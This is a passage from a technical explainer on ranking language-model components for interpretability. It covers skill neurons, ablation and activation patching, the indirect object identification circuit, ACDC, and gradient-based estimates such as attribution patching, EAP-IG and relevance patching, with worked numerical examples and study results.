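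The number of top-ranked units a researcher ablates also matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a localizer for grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. Ablating the top 0.5% of units lowered performance on a grammar benchmark by 5.34% on average, compared with 0.97% for random units. At 5% of units, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the larger drop would have occurred with random units too.

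### Skill neurons

A localizer contrasts inputs that need an ability with inputs that don't. Wang and colleagues instead looked for neurons whose activation predicts the right answer within a single task, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. They call these neurons skill neurons.

They first trained a soft prompt, a series of 127 adjustable vectors placed before the text, until RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, gave the right labels. The model's own weights stayed fixed. They then recorded each neuron's activation at the positions of these vectors and calculated its average over the training set. If the activation on a new review is above that average, the neuron counts as predicting "positive"; if below, "negative". A neuron that is right 10% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because its prediction can be reversed. So the score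 takes the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, picks the best position in the prompt, and averages over five separately trained prompts $P_1$ to $P_5$:

$$\text{Pred}(n) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\;\max_{p \in P_k}\;\max\big(\text{Acc}(n,p),\, 1-\text{Acc}(n,p)\big).$$

On a set of film reviews, the best neuron reached 92.0% accuracy, while the whole model with its trained prompt reached 91.6%. On tweets with three possible labels, a classifier using the top neurons reached 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the whole model. Training the prompt did not create these neurons. With random prompts, the best neuron still reached 78.1% on another set of film reviews, compared with 52.8% in a model with random weights.

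A neuron can have high accuracy without doing the classifying. Other components may have computed the answer before information from the review reaches the prompt positions, and the neuron may only register it. Wang and colleagues therefore added random noise to the activations of skill neurons, and the model's accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed random neurons. Neurons selected on one sentiment task also mattered more for other sentiment tasks than for unrelated ones. They also froze 98% of the neurons in the top nine layers at their average activations and trained the prompt again. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on film reviews and by 6.8 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. All of this evidence comes from one small model and classification tasks in English.

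In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to tasks without a fixed set of labels. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on a Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion weights, this time placing the prompt after the question. They then correlated each neuron's activation with any number they could attach to an example. For generated questions, they used a number indicating whether the example called for spatial reasoning or for a metaphor.

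For multiple-choice arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues used the model's own loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The ten examples on which the top neuron was least active were multiplications that can be settled by the last digit alone. For instance, the answer to 56510 × 52373 must end in 0, which rules out the options that don't. Nobody had labelled the examples for this shortcut, so the method is useful for generating hypotheses. But the result doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to take the shortcut. The neuron could respond to easy questions or to numbers ending in 0, and Zhao and colleagues leave tests of causation to future work.

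### Active without effect, quiet but needed

An activation score doesn't account for the neuron's output vector, the fixed vector that its activation scales. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.05. One with an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 1 contributes ten times as much. The effect of that contribution on the model's output also depends on whether later components respond to its direction and whether other neurons supply the same information. Scoring neurons one at a time also doesn't show whether the top ones work together as a group.

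Researchers studying image classifiers debated this years before anyone applied such scores to large language models. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) gave each unit a selectivity index: its average activation on its favourite class minus its average on the others, divided by the sum of the two. With only two classes, a neuron with ratio score $r$ has an index of $(r-1)/(r+1)$, so A scores 0.5 and B about 0.03, and both scores rank neurons in the same order apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Ablation showed little relation between a unit's selectivity and its importance for overall accuracy.

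*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that a unit selective for one class should matter for that class, not for overall accuracy, and found selectivity a reasonably good predictor of class-specific damage. But *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, put the correlation at only about 0.22 in magnitude and noted that many highly selective units were unimportant even for their own class. The objection is fair and applies to language models too, so neurons selected for code should be tested on code. But with a correlation that weak, a ranking by selectivity will still place many unimportant units near the top.

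Wang and colleagues tried the selectivity index on RoBERTa and found that disturbing the neurons it ranked highest did no more harm than disturbing random ones. Their own score, computed from the same kind of recording, did find neurons that mattered. Recorded activations can therefore contain information about importance, but how much of it a ranking captures depends on the statistic, and checking this requires an intervention.

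A ratio can also easily miss components that matter, because a neuron that is equally active on both collections scores about 1 however much the capability depends on it. In the LAPE experiment by Yin and colleagues, 14,304 neurons, about 1% of the total, were active across all five programming languages. Switching them off reduced the score in every language to zero.

A component with a high ratio can also be important to the model in general. When Pochinkov and Schoots used their method to remove toxic comments from Llama 2 7B, two small rounds of deletion reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test to 0%. They suspect they had deleted a few very active MLP neurons that the model relies on to normalise the residual stream.

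Units with low activity can also be important. In Jamaa and colleagues' experiments with a benchmark of mathematics problems, switching off the 1% of units least active on the arithmetic prompts did significantly more damage than switching off the most active 1% or a random 1%. Entries in the residual stream can be negative, so a unit at the bottom of a signed ranking may have a large negative value rather than one near zero. The result also complicates comparisons that use the least active units as the control, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did in 20 models, because removing those units may itself impair performance.

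A ranking can be consistent across samples and still be a poor guide to which components are safe to remove. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ranked the output dimensions of the attention and MLP weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B by mean absolute activation on general text. The ranking from 8 text samples correlated at 0.994 with the ranking from 128. They then removed the lowest-ranked 30% of dimensions, supposedly the safest to remove. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose to 139,874, which is worse than guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Removing the bottom 30% of a gradient-based ranking gave a perplexity of 98, although that ranking was less stable across samples.

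## Ranking components by ablation and activation patching

To find out what a model would do without a component, a researcher has to change the component's activation and run the rest of the model. Doing this for each component in turn gives a ranking by effect instead of activity. If $m(x)$ is the performance metric on an input $x$, the effect of component $c$ is

$$E(c) = m(x) - m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow \tilde a),$$

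where $a_c$ is the component's activation and $\tilde a$ is the value the researcher puts in its place. The importance score is the average of $E(c)$ over the target inputs. The formula leaves open where $\tilde a$ comes from and how to measure performance, and both choices can reorder the ranking.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a contrast input. Suppose the target prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". In the contrast prompt Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John". The researcher needs three kinds of run:

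1. a clean run on the target prompt, to measure the metric with nothing changed;
2. a corrupted run on the contrast prompt, to store every component's activation;
3. a patched run on the target prompt, in which one component outputs its stored activation from the corrupted run and all later components recompute as usual.

The researcher repeats only the patched run, once per component. Suppose the metric is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If patching one attention head lowers the metric from 3 to 1, the head's effect is 2. Dividing this by 6, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, gives one third.

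Researchers call this direction noising, because it damages a working run. In denoising they start from the corrupted run and restore one clean activation. With $x'$ for the contrast prompt, the two effects are

$$E_{\text{noise}}(c) = m(x) - m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')), \qquad E_{\text{denoise}}(c) = m(x' \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x)) - m(x').$$

If restoring the same head raises the metric from −3 to −2, its denoising effect is 1, half its noising effect. Both numbers are correct because noising measures what the head contributes while everything else works, and denoising measures what it can restore while everything else is still corrupted.

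Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. On a recording of rain, the model's score for "vacuum cleaner" was 0.002. Inserting the first MLP block's activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner raised the score to 7.753 and changed the model's answer. Patching the second or third block alone also changed the answer. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are responsible for the prediction. But every later layer depends on their output, so a large effect from patching an early block could mean only that the block carries information about the input, which later layers then classify.

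### Logit difference and KL divergence

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The metric in the example above is a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. The usual alternative is the KL divergence between the clean predictions $p$ and the patched predictions $q$,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

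summed over every token $t$ in the vocabulary.

Logit difference and KL divergence can give the same head very different scores. Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7, "John" 0.1 and "them" 0.2, and patching a head changes these to 0.35, 0.05 and 0.6. "Mary" is still seven times as likely as "John", so the logit difference stays at 1.95 and the head scores zero on that metric. The KL divergence is 0.33, because probability has moved from both names to "them", which is now the most likely token.

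KL divergence therefore picks up changes unrelated to the choice between the names. It is also never negative, so a head that suppresses the right answer gets a positive score, just like a head that promotes it. The logit difference keeps the sign, which matters for circuits where some heads suppress the right answer.

### What to put in place of the activation

Activation patching needs a contrast input for every target input. Ablation methods avoid this by using a replacement activation that works for any prompt, but each method assumes that its replacement is uninformative.

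Zero ablation is reasonable if zero is the component's neutral value, as it is for a neuron that rests at zero but not for one whose activation stays near 2.5 on all text. Mean ablation uses the average over a dataset, which may be a value the component never takes. For example, a head that outputs −5 on half the prompts and 5 on the rest has a mean of zero. Resampling copies the activation from another randomly chosen prompt, so the value is always realistic but carries information about the wrong prompt.

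Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that a replacement can do. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. To keep spoofing low, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm on the task:

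$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $L$ measures the distance between two predictions. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation, which uses the constant with the lowest expected loss. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. Resampling picks a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of optimal ablation is spoofing.

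Each method scored every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The table compares each method's ranking with the one from activation patching, which used contrast prompts with different names. For the median component, it also gives the effect under optimal ablation as a share of the effect under each method.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with patching | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's |
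|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

Zero ablation made the median component look nine times as important as optimal ablation did. Inflating every score by the same factor would not change the ranking, but zero ablation's correlation of 0.590 with the reference shows that it also changed the order considerably. Li and Janson use patching as the reference because its contrast prompts share most of their tokens with the targets, which limits spoofing. Patching is an imperfect reference because the patched value still depends on the prompt and can leak information that helps the model.

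The choice of replacement value also changes how good a circuit looks. For circuits of 1,000 edges, ablating everything outside the circuit with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than patching, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Li and Janson also compared the circuit researchers had worked out by hand with circuits found by an algorithm. The best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-made one under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less loss, so someone using resampling would have judged the hand-made circuit very poor.

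The same issue arises in denoising. To find where GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Li and Janson corrupted the subject's tokens and then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. When they corrupted the tokens with random noise, the most important group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, with the same model and facts, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% and the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell to 1.7%, making the location much sharper.

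Optimal ablation has the same drawback as mean ablation over the task's own prompts, because both preserve whatever a component supplies equally on all of them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an extreme case. Zeroing twelve MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on multiple-choice questions about capital cities, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. But replacing the first twelve neurons' activations with values from other capital questions hardly changed the lead, even when those questions had a different correct letter. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only 0.12 from question to question.

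Zero ablation would rank these neurons near the top and resampling would rank them near the bottom, and both rankings are valid. The model relies on the signal, so someone looking for everything the capability needs should keep the neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. Resampling from unrelated text could show whether the signal is specific to this kind of question, but it would also cause more spoofing.

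Ablation can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, an open model. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 48.0% when they replaced activations with zero, 49.7% with each neuron's mean, and 51.3% with its most common value. It fell to between 17.9% and 27.0% when they used activations from random or machine-generated text. The three constants gave similar results because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero, unlike the neurons Yavuz studied.

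### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit found with these tools performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for the attention heads that directly changed the scores of the two names, then for the heads that affected those heads. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

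In the prompt about the apple, "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. At the second "John", some heads mark the name as a repeat. Others carry this information to the last position, where it makes a later group of heads, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises the score of this correct name. A few other heads lower that score.

When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name instead. Tom McGrath and colleagues later reported similar compensation when they ablated whole layers of a language model, and called it the Hydra effect. This compensation is possible because later heads read the residual stream after the ablation has changed it.

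Backup heads can reverse a ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the name movers as a group and found an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Patching the name movers made the backups compensate, but patching the backups left the name movers unchanged. They then averaged over runs in which they held some later heads at their clean values so those heads couldn't compensate. The effect of the name movers rose to 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups.

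The backups' score of 0.74 is surprising because they supposedly act only when the name movers are missing, and an idle head would score zero. Either the backups already contribute something in the intact model, or activations from another prompt make them promote the wrong name, which would be spoofing.

### Redundant heads and jointly required heads

The table uses two heads, A and B, to illustrate the problem. Each head is either working or ablated, and the table gives the model's performance when either head is enough, when the task needs both, and when each supplies half.

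| Head A | Head B | Either is enough | Both needed | Each supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ablated | working | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| working | ablated | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating two heads one at a time doesn't measure the effect of removing both. Suppose removing both reduces performance on a task from 1 to 0. If either head is enough for the task, each scores 0. If the task needs both, each scores 1, so the scores add up to 2, twice the total performance. If each head independently contributes half the performance, each scores 0.5, and this is the only one of the three cases in which the scores are right.

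Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one head. When either head is enough, each scores 1, so denoising finds the redundant heads that noising misses. When the task needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, so each scores 0 and denoising misses them. In the last column, each head again scores 0.5.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. Testing every combination of components would identify the gates, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component, so 20 heads have over a million. Researchers have tried to account for combinations with less computation.

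### ACDC

One approach is to leave each unimportant connection ablated while testing the next, so that later tests reflect earlier removals. Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), in 2023. It treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and works as follows:

1. Start with every edge in the circuit $C$, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
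2. Take the component closest to the output.
3. Ablate one of the edges leading into it, for instance by passing along the value from a contrast prompt, and measure how far the predictions are from the full model's.
4. If the distance has grown by less than $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move back to the next component, until no edges remain to test.

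With $D(C)$ for the distance between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, usually KL divergence, the rule is to remove an edge $e$ whenever

$$D(C \setminus \{e\}) - D(C) < \tau.$$

Suppose heads A and B both feed into the same component and either is enough to preserve the model's predictions. If ACDC tests the edge from A first, the predictions don't change, so it removes the edge. When it then tests the edge from B, performance collapses because A's contribution is already gone, so it keeps that edge. Scoring each edge in the intact model would give both a score of zero and could leave the circuit with neither. ACDC avoids this, but it still keeps only one of the two edges. Which one it keeps depends on the order of testing, so its circuits can vary between runs.

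The resulting circuit can be faithful without being necessary. B alone performs the task when everything else is ablated, but ablating only B has no effect because A can still perform it.

The threshold also limits the damage from each removal, but not the total. With $\tau$ at 0.01, ACDC could remove 100 edges that each add 0.005 to the KL divergence, raising it by 0.5 in total. Each decision depends on the previous ones, so the tests have to run in sequence. Applying ACDC to the heads and blocks of Gemma-2-2B with 100 prompts would take about 2.65 million runs.

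Li and Janson instead gave each edge an adjustable strength and trained all the strengths together, penalising the number of edges kept. On indirect object identification, this produced a circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than in the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss. Gradient methods also avoid searching edge by edge, because they estimate the effects of all edges at once.

### Combining noising and denoising

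Chen and colleagues recover redundant edges by running a discovery method with both noising and denoising. In ACDC, they measure the effect of corrupting each edge in a clean run (noising) and of restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising). An edge that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate.

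These labels were checked on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small by removing either one or two edges into the same component. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. These results match the truth table, but the check isn't fully independent because the labels came from similar interventions.

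The gates also matched what researchers already knew about the circuit. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of heads that back each other up, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

Chen and colleagues compared the combined circuits with noising-only circuits on three tasks, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The two kinds were about equally faithful, but ablating the combined circuits harmed the model more, so they had captured more of what the model relies on. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. At 1,000 edges, combined ACDC circuits for indirect object identification differed from each other by about 22 fewer edges on average than noising-only ones did.

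The labels still depend on where the researcher cuts each ranking. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, an ADDER edge can fall below the cut in the denoising circuit and be mislabeled as part of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but a model may not have equal numbers of AND and OR edges. Comparing the two circuits also can't identify other relationships, such as two heads that each work alone but cancel each other out when combined.

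### Scoring sets of heads

JuntaLearner, a method from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, scores sets of components directly. It gives each attention head a number that controls its chance of being selected. At each step it selects several sets of heads, patches each set as a whole and measures the fall in the logit difference. It then adjusts the numbers to make sets with larger effects more likely.

The sets start large and shrink during training. A large set is likely to contain both a head and its backup, which reveals their joint effect. Smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in the same set. The method can also hold some later heads at their clean values to keep them from compensating, as in the name mover example. After training, it ranks the heads by the gradients it recorded along the way.

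They tested it on five tasks, including two-digit addition, in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. Each score is itself an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits, and the best possible score is 1. Their necessity measure doesn't subtract the damage from a random set, and their specificity measure is the damage to the target task minus the average damage to the other tasks.

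| Ranking method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| One head at a time, signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| One head at a time, size of effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than patching one head at a time. The best settings did better, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose them using the same scores that the table reports, which biases the comparison in JuntaLearner's favour. So, averaged over these tasks, redundancy harmed the simple ranking much less than the name mover example would suggest. It mattered more whether the ranking kept the sign of each effect. Ranking by absolute size puts heads that work against the right answer near the top, and removing those heads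 improves performance.

Holding later heads at their clean values also gave mixed results. Doing this for all the eligible heads lowered all three scores in Llama-3.1-8B and in GPT-2 Small, the model with the backup name movers. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. Starting training with large sets of heads improved all three scores in all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout.

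JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. It was two to eight times slower than separate patching on the two smaller models, because they have fewer heads to test.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Single-component scores become less informative as the components get smaller. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how ablating MLP neurons changed a model's loss on written chains of reasoning. The model had 250,880 of these neurons, and ablating one changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.059, so the order was almost entirely noise.

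Adding up the effects of ablating individual neurons didn't predict the effect of ablating them together. In 90% of groups of 100 neurons, the two had opposite signs. A better way of estimating single-neuron effects wouldn't solve this, because the effects are too small to measure.

On narrower tasks, the effects are large enough to measure, and redundancy varies a lot. Removing any one of the six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an" has almost no effect. But Shilov and colleagues also found a group that copies earlier text, in which removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would easily identify that neuron.

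Yavuz looked for redundancy in questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. The work started from a Goodfire demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to such a riddle but switched to "Simba" when researchers removed 18 neurons. To find out how many neurons such a change needs, Yavuz used three smaller models and selected 12 neurons for each question. The patched activations came from a question that asked only for the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

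Patching all 12 neurons in a group made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference, so a researcher who found either one could easily mistake it for the mechanism.

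Redundancy was more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 where it had a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so the comparison needs repeating on new questions.

These experiments show which neurons can redirect an answer, but not whether the model needs them to reach the right one. Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead in a typical case, so much of the effect came from disrupting the answer rather than from inserting the name "Simba".

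Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A neuron can therefore help recall a fact and still score close to zero when ablated alone. The neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still possible to interpret even though it was spread across many neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron raises the score of "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the evangelist who wrote the fourth Gospel. Ablating that neuron would lower the score in both cases without necessarily changing either answer.

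## Estimating every component's effect with gradients and cutting the ranking to a set

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, which means millions of runs when the components are neurons. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, instead estimates every component's effect on 100 prompts using 200 ordinary runs and 100 backward passes. A backward pass works back through the layers from the model's output, calculating how sensitive the output is to each activation. Training uses the same calculation, so standard software already does it efficiently.

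### Activation difference times gradient

The estimate assumes that the metric changes in a straight line as a component's activation changes. The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_c$ is the slope of that line, measured on the target prompt $x$. Moving the activation to its value on the contrast prompt $x'$ should then give

$$m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')) \approx m(x) + \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}.$$

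The effect of patching is $m(x)$ minus this value, so the estimated effect is

$$\hat E(c) = \big(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the target and 1 on the contrast, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A head or block outputs a vector, so the multiplication becomes a dot product. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all components at once. Unlike a ranking by activity, the estimate gives a neuron a low score if changing its activation barely changes the output.

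A straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the metric depends on an activation $a$ as $\min(1, 2a)$, so it rises until $a$ reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. The activation is 1 on the target prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at $a = 1$ is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. Using the gradient at the contrast value instead, which is 2, gives an estimate of 2, twice the true effect.

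Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining neural networks, reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. At 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the gradients are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, and multiplying it by the activation difference of 1 gives the right answer. In general, the result is still approximate. For example, five evenly spaced points would include the corner at 0.5, where the slope is ambiguous, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2.

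The choice of metric can also make every gradient zero. KL divergence does this when the gradients are taken in the clean run, where it is at its minimum. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoided the problem by using task metrics such as the logit difference.

### From components to edges

Syed and colleagues applied the estimate to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$ carries what $u$ adds to the residual stream, $z_u$. Its score multiplies the change in $z_u$ by the gradient at the input of $v$:

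$$s(u \to v) = \big(z_u(x) - z_u(x')\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}.$$

Each edge score combines one stored difference with one stored gradient, so scoring every edge between heads and blocks takes no more passes than scoring the heads and blocks themselves. EAP averages each edge's score over prompt pairs, ranks the edges by the absolute value of their average score and keeps the top $k$.

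On three tasks whose circuits researchers had worked out by hand, EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two and worse on the third. Its individual estimates were nevertheless poor. On a task about completing a Python function's documentation, in a small four-layer model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large as they should have been. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that both results can hold because recovering a circuit depends more on the order of the edges than on the size of their scores. However, hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard for judging recovery, as Li and Janson's comparison showed.

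Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to this method, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). They blend the token vectors of the contrast prompt with those of the target prompt in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. With five blends, this takes five backward passes per pair of prompts instead of one, regardless of the number of edges.

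Blending the inputs changes every activation, so the averaged gradient for a head doesn't quite describe what happens when only that head changes. Integrated gradients can also be computed by changing one head's activation at a time, which is closer to exact patching. But the number of passes then grows with the number of heads, which removes most of the reason for using gradients.

### Relevance patching

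*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a value from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the components that produced it. Researchers can compute this value with an ordinary backward pass that treats some parts of the calculation as constants.

One of these rules applies to activation functions such as SiLU, which Llama models use. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. When the input is −1.28, the output is −0.28 and the curve is at its lowest point, so the gradient is zero even though changing the input to 0 would raise the output by 0.28. Relevance patching holds $\sigma(x)$ at its current value of 0.22, so it treats the function as multiplication by 0.22 and predicts a change of 1.28 × 0.22 = 0.28. This prediction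 is exact because the new input is 0. If the new input were 1, the output would rise by 1.01, but the rule would predict only 0.50.

Where the model multiplies two signals, relevance patching uses a different rule to prevent double counting. If the signals are 2 and 3 and both fall to 0, their product falls by 6. Multiplying each difference by its gradient credits each signal with 6, a total of 12. The rule halves the gradients, so each signal gets 3. Relevance patching also treats attention weights as constants, along with the factor that normalises the residual stream before it enters each layer.

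Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect object identification prompts in eight models. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scores were almost uncorrelated with the exact effects (0.006), while relevance patching scores had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. A researcher also has to choose the rules for relevance patching again for a model with different kinds of layers.

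The table gives the number of passes each method needs for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of $N$ components | $N + 2$ | 0 |
| Attribution patching or EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with $m$ blends | $m + 2$ | $m$ |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 |

Relevance patching and EAP-IG often produce quite different rankings for the same task, so the extra accuracy of either doesn't settle which components matter.

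### Correcting the estimate with curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried to calculate the error of attribution patching and subtract it. With $\delta$ for the change in activation, the change in the metric is

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

Attribution patching uses only the slope term, $\nabla m \cdot \delta$. The next term uses the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The matrix would be enormous, but a second backward pass can compute $H\delta$ without building it.

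The curvature mostly comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of each neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

For large changes in activation, they also split $\delta$ into several steps and apply the correction at each one. This can be necessary, as in the $\min(1, 2a)$ example. At $a = 1$ the slope and curvature are both 0, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 0. Five steps starting at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

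The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual tasks, the model has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
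| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works well for indirect object identification, except that a single step overshoots badly in Pythia-410M, a small open model. On the factual tasks, most of the error remains whichever method is used. By Zhang and Wang's count, five-step correction and integrated gradients each need ten backward passes per head, and they were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible on models with eight billion weights, but they ran the five-step correction on Llama-3.1-8B, so it is hard to see why only one of the two would be feasible.

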